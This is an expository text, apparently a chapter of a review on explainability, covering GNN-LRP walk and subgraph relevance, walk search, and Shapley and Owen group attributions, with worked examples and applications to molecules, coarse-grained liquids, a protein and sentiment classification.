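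The implementation is short because automatic differentiation performs most of the computation. It rewrites each layer so that the output stays the same but the gradients correspond to LRP shares, then uses a mask to control which nodes the gradient can pass through. Allowing one node per layer gives the score of a single walk, and allowing all the nodes of $S$ in every layer gives the subgraph score.

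sGNN-LRP makes it cheap to score a given subgraph, but it doesn't choose the subgraph. A graph of 25 nodes has 53,130 subgraphs of five nodes, which at 4.2 milliseconds each would take almost four minutes. Xiong and colleagues use a greedy search instead, adding whichever node raises the score most. Building up five nodes in this way takes 115 evaluations, or about half a second. The search can go wrong when nodes matter only together. If two atoms each add nothing alone but 0.6 as a pair, neither looks worth adding first.

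### Discounting walks that leave

Summing only the walks that stay inside the subgraph excludes even a walk that takes six of its seven steps inside a functional group. Xiong and colleagues argue that the model should make nearly the same prediction from an important subgraph alone, and that its prediction should change sharply when the subgraph is missing. The sum over inside walks addresses only the first condition.

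They therefore introduce a discount $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$R^{S}_{\alpha}=\sum_{W\text{ touches }S}\alpha^{\,n(W)}R_W,$$

where $n(W)$ is the number of positions at which the walk is outside $S$. Walks that never touch $S$ count for nothing. With $\alpha=0$ only the inside walks remain, which gives the original score. With $\alpha=1$ every walk that touches $S$ counts in full, so the score is the output minus the relevance that lies entirely in the rest of the graph.

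In the example, the walks BCB and CBB each have one position outside {A, B}. The score of {A, B} is $1.0+0.5\times(-0.5)+0.5\times0.2=0.85$ with $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.7 with $\alpha=1$. The effect on {C} is larger relative to its score, which is 0.1 with $\alpha=0$, 0.025 with $\alpha=0.5$ and −0.2 with $\alpha=1$. C by itself is weak positive evidence, but the walks that contain both C and B lower the prediction more than they raise it.

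The discount doesn't restore conservation. The scores of {A, B} and {C} add up to 0.875 with $\alpha=0.5$ and to 0.5 with $\alpha=1$, but the output is 0.8. A walk that crosses between the two subgraphs now counts toward both, with a weight in each that depends on how many of its steps fall there. Discounted scores are useful for ranking subgraphs, but they can't be read as shares of the prediction.

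Two backward passes are enough to compute these scores. The first propagates relevance through all nodes, multiplying it by $\alpha$ at each node outside $S$. The result includes walks that never visit $S$, each weighted by $\alpha^{L+1}$, so the second pass computes their weighted total and subtracts it. For {A, B} with $\alpha=0.5$, the first pass gives 0.8625. The walk CCC contributes $0.125\times0.1=0.0125$ of this, and subtracting it leaves 0.85.

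The best value of $\alpha$ depends on the data. On BA-2motif, where the network has to recognise which of two motifs a graph contains, Xiong and colleagues ordered the nodes by greedy search and checked whether the first five made up the motif. Values near zero worked best, as one would expect, because the rest of each graph is random and walks that enter it carry no useful information.

Nobody knows the correct explanation for the molecules in MUTAG or the sentences in Graph-SST2, so the team added or removed nodes in order of relevance and tracked how the output changed. An $\alpha$ above zero often gave a better order. The researchers expected this for removal, since the discount accounts for what happens when a subgraph is missing, but it sometimes happened when they added nodes too. The best value differed between the two data sets, between adding and removing, and between positive and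 negative examples.

With the best $\alpha$ for each method, sGNN-LRP beat GNNExplainer, gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM in six of eight comparisons. These results probably overstate the benefit of the discount a little, because the team chose $\alpha$ using the same measure it then reported. It left a procedure for choosing $\alpha$ in advance to future work. Without such a procedure, $\alpha=0$ is the safer default, because the result has a definite meaning and one can report the crossing walks separately.

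### Finding the most relevant walks

A subgraph score measures how much relevance lies inside a group but doesn't identify the walks that carry it. If a GNN predicts that a person will catch a disease, an investigator may want the probable chain of infection and not just a list of the people involved. Finding the most relevant walks by scoring and sorting all of them again takes exponential time.

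*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake et al., ICML 2023, posted to arXiv in 2026) avoids this by replacing the sum at each layer with a maximum. For positive numbers, the larger of $ab$ and $ac$ is $a$ times the larger of $b$ and $c$, so the method can find the best continuation from each position once, then store and reuse it.

Negative shares complicate the search because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. If $a=-1$, $b=2$ and $c=3$, then $ab=-2$ is larger than $ac=-3$, even though $b$ is smaller than $c$. The method therefore searches for the walks with the largest absolute scores and then keeps the positive ones. To find the second-best walk, it groups the remaining walks by the layer at which they first depart from the best one, finds the best walk in each group and compares them. Repeating this gives as many walks as the user wants.

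The second complication is that a node contains many neurons. The search is exact for routes through individual neurons. On a graph from BA-2motif, it found the 100 strongest in 3.4 seconds, while an exhaustive search took more than three hours. But such a list is repetitive. In one graph, the top 54 routes had the same score to seven decimal places and all used the same pair of neuron positions in the middle layers. Readers usually want routes through nodes, which means first adding up the scores of the neuron routes within each walk. For example, a walk with three neuron routes of 0.3 has a total of 0.9 and ranks above a walk with a single route of 0.5, but a search for the best neuron route would return the walk with the single route.

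For node walks, Xiong and colleagues use an approximation called AMP-ave, which chooses each next node as if all the neurons in a node divided their relevance in the same way. They compared it with exhaustive search on ten graphs from each of four data sets. AMP-ave found most of the right walks when $\gamma$ was at least 0.2 but did poorly when $\gamma$ was zero. Its assumption seems reasonable at the usual settings, where the average similarity between the neurons' patterns was above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, but there is no guarantee that it holds for other networks.

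The largest test used simulated epidemics among 1,000 people, 2% of whom were infected at the start. In each of four time steps, every carrier infected each contact with a probability of 0.6. The team trained a four-layer GCN on 80 such epidemics to predict who would be infected at the end. On 20 others, its predictions were 82.5% accurate, close to the 83.1% achievable by someone who knew the simulation's rules. For people the network predicted would be infected, the five most relevant walks included the true chain of infection 94.2% of the time. Chains assembled from the edges with the highest integrated-gradients scores did clearly worse.

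Finding the top walk took 0.14 seconds, and finding the top 25 took 1.2 seconds. The team estimated that scoring every walk would take more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years. The network was nearly as accurate as possible in this test, so it had probably learned the actual routes of infection. With a poor network, a walk search might return routes that matter to the prediction but not to the epidemic.

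He, Rafiey and colleagues later gave an exact algorithm for finding the single most relevant node walk in GNNs without skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry information past a layer. The algorithm takes about as long as the approximate method, AMP-ave, and outperformed it in their experiments, so it is the better choice for these networks.

The scores of the top walks need not add up to the output. In the example, the three highest-scoring walks, ABB, BAB and AAA, total 0.9, while the output is 0.8. These three also leave out BCB, whose score of −0.5 is the largest in absolute value. Listing a few top walks along with the scores of the subgraphs they pass through shows both the routes and the subgraph totals.

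### Merging nodes into super-nodes

Another way to reduce the number of walks is to pool nodes before computing them. Schnake and colleagues suggest merging nodes into super-nodes, scoring the walks between these, and then expanding only the most relevant walks into walks between the original nodes. In a molecule of 20 atoms and a network of three layers, there are $20^4=160{,}000$ sequences of atoms. Merging the atoms into four groups of five leaves $4^4=256$ sequences of groups. Expanding the three most relevant adds $3\times5^4=1{,}875$ sequences of atoms, for a total of 2,131.

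Unlike subgraph scores, the scores of walks between super-nodes add up to the output, because each original walk belongs to exactly one super-node walk. If we merge B and C in the example into a super-node X, AAA keeps its 0.2, AXX gets 0.4 from ABB, XAX gets 0.3 from BAB, and XXX gets −0.1 from the remaining walks, for a total of 0.8. Walks that cross between A and X have their own scores instead of being left in a remainder.

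However, cancellation can cause the search to miss important walks. XXX has the smallest score of the four, so a search that expanded only the strongest would skip it. Yet XXX contains BCB, the strongest single walk in the network. Its score is small because three positive walks almost cancel BCB's −0.5. Schnake and colleagues also suggest abandoning a walk early when its partial score falls below a threshold. This carries the same risk, because a partial score sums over all the ways the walk could continue. They report no test of how often either shortcut misses an important walk. Choosing super-nodes that the network treats as units, such as chemical groups, should help but can't rule out the problem.

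One can also pool walks by layer, keeping only some of the positions along each walk. Schnake and colleagues did this with VGG-16, treating the positions in its feature maps as the nodes of a grid. The network has too many layers for complete walks to be practical, so they recorded only where a walk entered and left each block of layers and summed over everything in between. Positions seven steps apart in a block's output depend on separate parts of its input, so one backward pass could compute the walks for a whole grid of such positions, and 49 passes covered the block.

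For a photograph of a teapot, the walks in the third block of layers followed local edges. In the fourth block they converged on the handle, spout and knob, and in the fifth on the centre of the pot. The network was already known to use arms wrongly as evidence for "dumbbell", and a photograph of an arm holding a dumbbell showed where this error arose. The third and fourth blocks processed the arm and the dumbbell separately, and in the fifth the walks from both met near the wrist. A pixel heatmap could show that both were relevant, but not that the network had combined them or at what depth.

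## Subgraph scores in molecules, proteins and sentences

A walk's score shows how several nodes of a graph acted together, but nobody can read thousands of walks. Researchers therefore group the walks into units that specialists already use, such as the bonds of a molecule, pairs of particles in a liquid or phrases in a sentence. They have mostly checked the results against established science. Agreement is fairly weak evidence, because people who already know the answer can choose a grouping that produces it. A separate experiment that could have contradicted the scores is stronger evidence, but only a few applications have one.

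### Bonds and poles in small molecules

Schnake and colleagues trained SchNet on 110,000 molecules from QM9, a dataset of small molecules with properties calculated using quantum mechanics. The network predicts atomization energy, the energy needed to separate a molecule into single atoms. Its average error on 13,885 other molecules was 0.015 electronvolts. SchNet takes the elements and the distances between atoms as input, but not the bond types.

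For the explanation, the team defined energy so that molecules that are hard to break have high values. In paracetamol, the most relevant walks stayed on one atom or crossed a single edge, usually a bond, so grouping walks by bond loses little information. The bonds of the aromatic ring (a ring of atoms that share some of their electrons) contributed strongly to the energy, and regions with single bonds contributed negatively. Across 1,000 random molecules, the average contribution per bond rose with bond order (the number of electron pairs two atoms share).

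This agrees with chemistry, since bonds of higher order take more energy to break. Schnake and colleagues conclude that SchNet inferred the bond types from the data, but it may simply associate shorter distances with stronger bonds. Bonds of higher order are shorter, with two carbon atoms about 1.54 ångströms apart in a single bond, 1.34 in a double bond and 1.20 in a triple bond. SchNet receives these distances and could hardly predict energies so well without making that association. The result is a good check that the pooled scores recover a pattern the network must be using, but it doesn't show that the network represents bond types as such.

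The team also explained SchNet's predictions of the dipole moment, a vector that measures how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. The network outputs the vector's length, which generally isn't the sum of the lengths of the atoms' contributions. Suppose two atoms contribute the vectors (1, 4) and (2, 0). Their sum is (3, 4), with a length of 5, but their separate lengths are 4.1 and 2, which add up to 6.1. Schnake and colleagues therefore fixed the direction of the predicted dipole and explained the part of each contribution that points along it. In the example, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the contributions become 3.8 and 1.2, which add up to 5.

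They then grouped the walks by length. In paracetamol, walks with one edge marked the positive and negative poles. Walks that stayed on one atom reflected its electronegativity, or how strongly it attracts electrons. Walks with three edges seemed to dampen the contributions of the one-edge walks, an effect that disappears when walks of all lengths are added up. Over 1,000 molecules, the relevance again lined up with the poles. Chemists would expect this, because charges make a larger dipole when they are further apart.

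### The nitro group and its ring

Some chemical properties depend on units larger than a bond. Xiong and colleagues explained a network that predicts mutagenicity, the tendency of a substance to cause mutations. In their example molecule, a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) sits next to an aromatic carbon ring. Subgraph relevance showed strong joint contributions from carbon with nitrogen and from nitrogen with oxygen, which scores for individual atoms can't show.

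Suppose the walks on nitrogen alone have a total relevance of 0.1, those on oxygen alone 0.1, and those that visit both 0.8. An atom-wise method might split the 0.8 evenly, giving each element 0.5. A chemist could conclude that nitrogen and oxygen are both warning signs wherever they occur. The subgraph scores are 0.1 for nitrogen, 0.1 for oxygen and 1.0 for the two together, so most of the relevance comes from the combination.

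Xiong and colleagues support their finding with experimental work by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi, whose 2005 paper derived substructures linked to mutagenicity. The molecules in the data set come from the same paper, so the agreement shows that the network picked up a pattern in its data and that subgraph relevance can display it, but doesn't independently confirm that the pattern holds for other compounds. That would require new measurements, for example on pairs of compounds that differ only in the nitro group.

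### Pairs and triplets of particles

In liquids and proteins, chemists often want to know how much of the energy comes from pairs of particles and how much from larger groups. This matters especially in coarse-grained simulations, which save time by replacing several atoms with one particle, called a bead. With fewer particles, the energy function becomes more complicated, and the interaction of two beads may depend on where a third one is. A GNN can learn such a function from detailed simulations, but it gives only the total energy. *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) used GNN-LRP to divide this total among pairs and triplets.

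They grouped the walks by the set of beads they visit:

$$R_{ij}=\sum_{W\text{ visits exactly }i,j}R_W,\qquad R_{ijk}=\sum_{W\text{ visits exactly }i,j,k}R_W.$$

Unlike subgraph relevance, these two-body and three-body terms leave out walks that stay on fewer of the beads. They equal the interactions found by inclusion and exclusion, with single beads as the groups, so the terms of all sizes add up to the total relevance. (Read literally, the paper's formulas also admit walks on fewer beads. But the paper reports strong pair terms for methane together with triplet terms near zero, which fits only the stricter definition.)

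An older method, many-body decomposition, runs the network on isolated groups of beads and subtracts the energies of their parts. The two-body term is then

$$\Delta E_{ij}=E(i,j)-E(i)-E(j).$$

Bonneau and colleagues found this method's results for the liquids noisy and uninformative because it takes each pair out of its surroundings. GNN-LRP scores the pair within the liquid, so its two-body terms depend partly on other nearby beads. *Resolving the Body-Order Paradox of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes the contributions of groups of different sizes in such networks as implicit and inseparable. The pooled terms are therefore one way of dividing the energy, not intermediate quantities that the network computes.

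The terms also have no unit of energy. These networks use a smooth activation function instead of rectifiers, which makes the division by LRP approximate, and the scores no longer add up to the predicted energy. One can use them to compare the strength of two interactions within a model, but not to determine how many kilojoules a contact contributes.

### Methane and water

The team tested the method on two liquids whose behaviour is well known. Methane molecules attract each other weakly, while water molecules form hydrogen bonds, which favour particular angles. Each molecule was represented by a single bead at the position of its carbon or oxygen atom. For each liquid, the team trained two GNN architectures, PaiNN and SO3Net. In simulations, all four models reproduced the radial distribution function, which describes how many neighbours a molecule has at each distance.

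The output is now an ordinary energy, so negative relevance means that an interaction stabilises the liquid (the opposite of the convention for the QM9 molecules). In all four models, two-body relevance rose steeply at very short distances, consistent with the repulsion that keeps the beads from overlapping. In water it dipped below zero at about 3 ångströms, the distance of a molecule's nearest neighbours. It faded to zero at the cutoff, the distance beyond which the network doesn't connect two beads. The networks' cutoff function enforces this fading, so it is weak evidence of what they learned.

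The liquids differed most in the three-body terms. For methane, these were close to zero. For water, the strongest stabilising terms in both networks came from triplets with an angle of 50 to 60 degrees, which occur when a water molecule sits in a gap of the liquid's tetrahedral arrangement. Closely packed triplets had destabilising terms.

The three-body terms for water combine two kinds of walk. *Peering inside the black box* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, had kept them separate. The networks had three interaction blocks, so each walk has four positions, and a walk over three beads must visit one bead twice. The walk contains a self-loop if the two visits are consecutive, as in *iijk*, but not if another bead comes between them, as in *ijki*. When all three beads are connected to each other, there are 18 possible walks of each kind.

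In these networks, self-loops come from skip connections. The researchers expected a bead's own features to dominate any walk that contains a self-loop, so they plotted walks with and without self-loops separately against the angle. The walks without self-loops were stabilising and favoured 50 to 60 degrees. Those with self-loops were mostly destabilising and depended more on distance than on angle. The researchers' explanation is that the walks with self-loops correct the two-body terms, which on their own would give the liquid too much structure. Pooling all 36 walks at each angle would have partly cancelled the two effects.

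The journal version pools the walks' scores instead of sorting the walks, and plots the result against both the triplet's largest angle and the length of the side opposite it. The destabilising terms then appear at the shortest distances for each angle, away from the strongest stabilising ones. Sorting the triplets by shape thus partly separates the two kinds of term, as sorting the walks did before.

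If three-body interactions matter in water but not in methane, a model with only pair interactions should work for methane and fail for water. The team built such models with inverse Monte Carlo, which fits a pair energy to the radial distribution function. The methane model reproduced the angles between neighbouring molecules, but the water model did not. This test doesn't use relevance scores, so it independently confirms that coarse-grained water needs more than pair interactions. It doesn't show that the score for any particular angle is right.

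Because PaiNN and SO3Net agree, the pattern is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one architecture. However, both networks learned from the same simulations, and the team explained both with the same kind of LRP, so an error in the data or the method could affect both.

Comparing the architectures exposed a fault in the PaiNN model of methane. A few triplets had stabilising terms although two of their beads were only 3.15 ångströms apart, a distance at which repulsion should dominate. The SO3Net model had no such terms. The training data contained very few arrangements of this kind. The faulty terms were about ten times weaker than the two-body repulsion, so simulations with the model looked normal, and the researchers would not have noticed the problem without the relevance scores.

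The same approach can measure the interactions of single atoms. Comparing the pooled relevance of different pairs of elements shows how strongly they interact, and plotting it against distance shows how far the interaction reaches. Researchers analysed atomistic SchNet and PaiNN models this way and compared the results with basic principles of chemistry. Models that departed too far from these principles produced unstable simulations. This is stronger evidence than agreement with theory alone, because relevance is calculated without using the stability of the simulation.

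### A protein in four states

Unlike the identical beads in methane or water, the beads in a protein stand for different amino acids. Bonneau and colleagues trained PaiNN on simulations of NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids, with one bead for each. When folded, it has a helix and three strands, and the first strand pairs with the other two. Fixed formulas supplied the energy of bonds, bond angles and close-range repulsion, so the relevance scores cover only the energy the network added.

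The team compared the two-body terms in the folded state, the unfolded state and two intermediate states on different folding routes.

| State | Two-body relevance |
|---|---|
| Folded | Stabilising terms mostly within the helix and between paired strands |
| Unfolded | Stabilising and destabilising terms, also outside these structures |
| Intermediate 1 | Close to the folded state, but less stabilising between strands 1 and 2 |
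| Intermediate 2 | Less stabilising in the helix and between strands 1 and 3; strands 1 and 2 correctly paired |

Earlier simulation studies had found the same two folding routes, so the evidence is again agreement with known results. Part of the pattern also follows from the shapes alone, since the bead positions show that strands 1 and 2 are not correctly paired in the first intermediate.

The scores do add the strength and sign of each contact. Between strands 1 and 3, for example, most of the strong contacts were stabilising, but the one between valine 3 and glutamate 38 was destabilising. Valine repels water and glutamate carries a charge, so chemists would expect contact between them to be unfavourable. The pair is also repulsive in Martini 3, a widely used set of coarse-grained energy formulas. But the model contains no separate water molecules, so a term for two amino acids may include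 the effect of the water around them.

The researchers also altered the protein by changing the identity of one bead. When they replaced isoleucine 4 with asparagine, which mixes well with water, the contacts between that position and water-repelling amino acids in the neighbouring strands became much less stable. Replacing leucine 30 with the larger phenylalanine destabilised the whole helix and weakened contacts between strands 1 and 3 that did not involve the altered bead. The team takes this weakening as a sign that the network had learned interactions among more than two beads.

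Laboratory experiments had shown that both positions help to stabilise the folded protein, and the network was trained on simulations, not on those experiments. The mutations are therefore a better test than the folding routes, but a limited one, because the team chose two positions already known to matter and compared only the direction of the effect. A harder test would score many mutations, including harmless ones, and compare the ranking with measured changes in stability. Bonneau and colleagues present all three systems as validation on familiar cases and leave the search for new scientific knowledge to later work.

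### Word combinations and actors' names

When a sentence is represented as a graph, the nodes are words and the edges come from its grammatical structure. Schnake and colleagues trained a two-layer graph convolutional network to classify film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. They explained the difference between the network's scores for the two classes. In a sentence with mixed opinions, the walks over "the best movies" had positive relevance and those over "boring pictures" had negative relevance.

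The same sentence contained the words "didn't like". For comparison, the team explained a bag-of-words model, which adds up evidence from single words and ignores the connections between them. That model counted "like" as positive despite the word before it. The GNN did not, because walks joined "like" to its neighbours. The explanation is checked against a reader's own understanding of the sentence. One sentence can show that the network handled a negation correctly, but not how often it does so.

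Explanations of other sentences revealed weaknesses. The network classified a sarcastic sentence as positive, and the relevant walks were short, positive phrases such as "more entertained". Recognizing sarcasm often requires connecting words that are far apart in the sentence, which no single walk could do because the network's two layers limit each walk to three words. In another sentence, "Hugh Grant" counted as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative, although neither actor's name indicates whether the reviewer liked the film.

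To find such biases without reading each explanation, the team averaged each walk's relevance over the whole data set and grouped the walks by the number of different words in them. Among single words, "solidly" and "wonderfully" ranked near the top, as expected, but so did the name "lewis". Combinations with strongly negative scores included "dead weight" and "no more". A rare word can reach the top because of just a few sentences, so the ranking needs some care.

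The relevance scores for the names conflict with common sense, which points to a problem. A simple experiment could confirm it by replacing "Sandra Bullock" with another name, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged, and checking whether the prediction becomes more positive. Repeating this with many names and sentences would show how large the bias is, which can't be determined from the relevance scores of a single sentence.

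### The arm and the dumbbell

The walks through VGG-16 that met near the wrist of an arm holding a dumbbell suggest a similar mistake in an image network. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka reported in 2015, using a different method, that such networks associate dumbbells with arms, and the relevance on the arm agrees with their finding. The claim that the network joins the two objects in the fifth block is new, and only the walks support it.

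The way Schnake and colleagues drew the walks makes this claim less certain. From each position at the start of a block, they drew one arrow to the relevance-weighted average of the positions where its walks left the block. If half of the relevance went to column 4 and half to column 8, the arrow would point to column 6, although none of the relevance went there. The wrist lies between the forearm and the dumbbell, so averaging could also make arrows meet near it.

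One could test the claim by blanking out the arm, then the dumbbell, then both in the activations entering the fifth block, and measuring the change in the block's output each time. If the block only passes the two objects on separately, the change from blanking out both should equal the sum of the two single changes. A clear difference from that sum would show that the block combines them.

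## Scoring groups directly instead of adding up their parts

A pooled score for the rooster's head is the sum of its pixels' individual scores. One could also score the head as a single feature by hiding or showing all of it at once. The two scores can differ because networks often respond to combinations of features, and each method divides the credit for a combination among its members in its own way.

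### Tying features together

With integrated gradients, pooling and direct scoring always agree. To score a group $I$ as one feature, tie its members together so that they move from the baseline to their actual values at the same pace. By the chain rule, the score of the tied group is

$$\int_0^1\sum_{i\in I}(x_i-x'_i)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,dt=\sum_{i\in I}R_i,$$

with the gradients taken along the usual straight path. The method already moves all features at the same pace, so tying some of them together changes nothing.

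Occlusion does not have this property. For $f=x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, removing either feature alone lowers the output by 1, so the pooled score is 2, but removing both also lowers it by only 1. For $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$ at the same point, removing either feature alone changes nothing, so the pooled score is 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1. The product resembles evidence that only works in combination, while the maximum resembles duplicate evidence, such as two eyes when one is enough to recognise a face.

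Occlusion scores for small patches therefore can't be added up into scores for larger ones, and one has to run the test again with larger patches. Integrated gradients give the pair a total of 1 in both examples. (For the maximum, the path runs along a line of ties, where the gradient has no unique value, but any way of breaking the ties gives the same total.)

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint profit among players. In an explanation, the players are features. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others take baseline values. Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders:

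$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In any one order the credits add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, so the averages do too, and conservation holds. The feature that comes second gets 1 for the product, and the one that comes first gets 1 for the maximum. Each feature therefore scores 1/2 in both cases, and the pair's total of 1 matches its direct score.

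With three features, adding up the parts' scores can give a different result from scoring the group directly. Suppose the output is 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise. The last feature to arrive gets all the credit, and each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3. Adding the scores of features 1 and 2 gives 2/3. But if {1, 2} is treated as a single player, there are only two players and each arrives last half the time, so the group scores 1/2.

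For the function $x_1x_2x_3$, integrated gradients give a group of two features a score of 2/3, whether we add the features' scores or tie the features into one variable. So consistency between levels isn't enough to decide whether the right score is 2/3, which weights all three features equally, or 1/2, which weights the pair and the remaining feature equally.

### When pooled and direct scores agree

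One can find the cases in which the two Shapley scores differ by splitting the output into interaction terms, with the same inclusion and exclusion that separates the interactions of subgraphs. Each set of features $T$ gets a term $m_T$, the part of the output that appears only when all of $T$ is present, so that (measuring outputs from the baseline)

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m_T.$$

The maximum of two features, for instance, has terms of 1 for each feature alone and −1 for the pair. The Shapley value divides every term equally among its members, so $\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}m_T/|T|$. Summing these values over a group $I$ therefore gives the group a fraction $|T\cap I|/|T|$ of each term. If the groups themselves are the players, the Shapley value divides each term equally among the groups that contain at least one of its members.

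| Where the term's features lie | Share of group $I$, pooled | Share of group $I$, scored directly |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, in $I$ | 1 | 1 |
| Two features, both in $I$ | 1 | 1 |
| Two features, one in $I$ and one in another group | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three features, two in $I$ and one in another group | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Three features in three groups, one of them $I$ | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 100 features, 99 in $I$ and one in another group | 0.99 | 1/2 |

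The two methods always agree on terms with one or two features. They agree on a term with three or more only if its features all lie inside one group or are spread evenly over the groups they touch. Differences from several terms can also cancel. The last row matters most for images, where an object may depend on hundreds of pixels at once. Pooling then divides the credit roughly by area, so a large region gets most of it even if a small one is just as indispensable.

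One way to avoid the problem is to choose groups that don't interact. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) gives the example $f=x_1+2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0. All three features have a Shapley value of 1, although setting $x_2$ or $x_3$ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it by only 1. The method puts $x_2$ and $x_3$ into one group with a score of 2. To find such groups, it checks whether the joint effect of two sets of features equals the sum of their separate effects, and halves one of the sets if it doesn't. This takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps. When features interact only within their own group, pooling, direct scoring and occlusion all give the same result. In an image network, however, nearly every pixel probably interacts with some others, so the groups would depend heavily on the threshold below which interactions are ignored.

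### The case for scoring groups directly

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, argue for treating the groups as the players from the start. Their first reason is that this takes less computation. An exact Shapley value for one of $M$ features has $2^{M-1}$ terms, and for one of $G$ groups it has $2^{G-1}$. Going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion. The 49 squares of the rooster image would still need sampling, since $2^{48}$ terms are far too many to calculate.

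Their other reason is that related features share credit. In a model of house prices, floor area and number of rooms carry largely the same information, so each may get a small score even if size matters a great deal. A single score for the group shows how much size matters. Pooling would also combine the small scores, but Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer it, since the sums generally aren't the groups' Shapley values and take longer to compute. They prove that the sums equal the groups' Shapley values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. These conditions are stricter than necessary, because they rule out pairwise interactions between groups, which don't affect the equality.

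Another argument concerns how people happen to record their data. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a model that estimates the risk that a borrower defaults. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, it is

$$f=\sigma(-10+x_1+2x_2+x_3),$$

where $x_1$ counts payments up to three months late, $x_2$ counts payments more than three months late, and $x_3$ stands for income. A bank could just as well record the total number of late payments, $x_1+x_2$, together with $x_2$. The model would change its formula but not its predictions.

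In their example, a borrower has the values 0, 40 and 20, and the baseline is zero. In the first version, $x_1$ equals its baseline and contributes nothing, while either of the other two features is enough to raise the output from about 0 to about 1. The payment features have a pooled Shapley value of 1/2. In the second version, both payment features equal 40, so any one of the three features is enough. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3, which raises the pooled value of the payment features to 2/3. Part of the problem is that the calculation includes impossible borrowers, such as one with 40 seriously late payments out of a total of zero.

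The group of payment features gets 1/2 in both versions when scored directly. Chen and colleagues prove that no reversible recoding within a group changes its direct Shapley value. Pooled integrated gradients do not change under any reversible linear recoding. In this example, they give the payment features 0.8 in both versions, because those features contribute 80 points of the 100-point rise in the sum inside the function. The individual scores change from 0 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.4, so only the group's score is safe to report.

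### The case for pooling

Direct scoring requires a new computation for every grouping. Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for choosing groups and suggest trying several. With pooled scores, trying another grouping means adding up the same numbers differently. Someone unsure whether to explain a photograph by objects, superpixels or a grid can compute one heatmap and decide afterwards.

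Adding up individual scores is useful in genetics. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained two networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast tumour stage from gene activity. Their method, DeepSHAP, approximates Shapley values by passing scores backwards through the network and averaging over many baselines. They then added up the gene scores within biological pathways. Because one gene can belong to several pathways, they scaled the sums down to remove double counting, and they reported genes outside all pathways as a remainder. Direct group Shapley values require each gene to belong to exactly one group, so they cannot be used with overlapping pathways. Researchers can also reuse the same gene scores with another catalogue of gene sets.

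Direct scores also depend on how the rest of the input is divided. Suppose the network needs both the rooster's comb and the sky behind it. Treated as two players, they score 1/2 each. If a segmentation algorithm cuts the sky into ten pieces and the network needs all of them, there are eleven players and the comb's score falls to 1/11, though neither the comb nor the network has changed. Pooling pixel scores avoids this because the comb's total doesn't depend on how the sky's pixels are grouped.

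### Owen values

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, scores groups and their members so that the members' scores always add up to the group's score. Like the Shapley value, it averages over orders, but only those in which each group's members arrive consecutively. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, there are four such orders: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. If all three features are required for the output, feature 3 is last in two of the orders, and features 1 and 2 are last in one each. The Owen values are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The values for features 1 and 2 add up to 1/2, which is their group's score as a single player.

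For a feature $i$ in group $I$, the formula has one sum over the other groups and one over the other members of the same group:

$$\Omega_i=\sum_{H}\sum_{S\subseteq I\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|H|!\,(G-|H|-1)!}{G!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(|I|-|S|-1)!}{|I|!}\,\big[v(Q_H\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup S)\big].$$

$H$ runs over all subsets of the other $G-1$ groups, and $Q_H$ contains all the features in the groups in $H$. Each of the other groups is therefore either completely present or completely absent, while members of the feature's own group can appear in any combination.

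The idea extends to groups within groups, which form a tree. If the ten pieces of sky are branches of one "sky" group, the comb still gets 1/2 and each piece of sky gets 1/20. A reader can then move from the whole image to its objects and then to their parts, and at every step the scores of the parts add up to the score of the whole.

However, the scores depend on the tree. With the groups {1} and {2, 3} instead, the three features score 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Feature 1's score has doubled, although all three features play identical roles in the model. A difference between two Owen values may therefore reflect the tree rather than the network, so anyone reporting these values should also show the tree.

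### Trees for images

Owen values for images usually come from binary trees, in which every region $T$ splits into two smaller ones, $T_1$ and $T_2$. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write the calculation for a pixel $i$ in $T_1$ as a recursion:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1).$$

$Q$ is the part of the image outside $T$ that is already visible. The formula scores $T_1$ once with its sibling visible and once with its sibling hidden, then averages the two scores. When a region can't be split any further, its pixels share the change in output equally.

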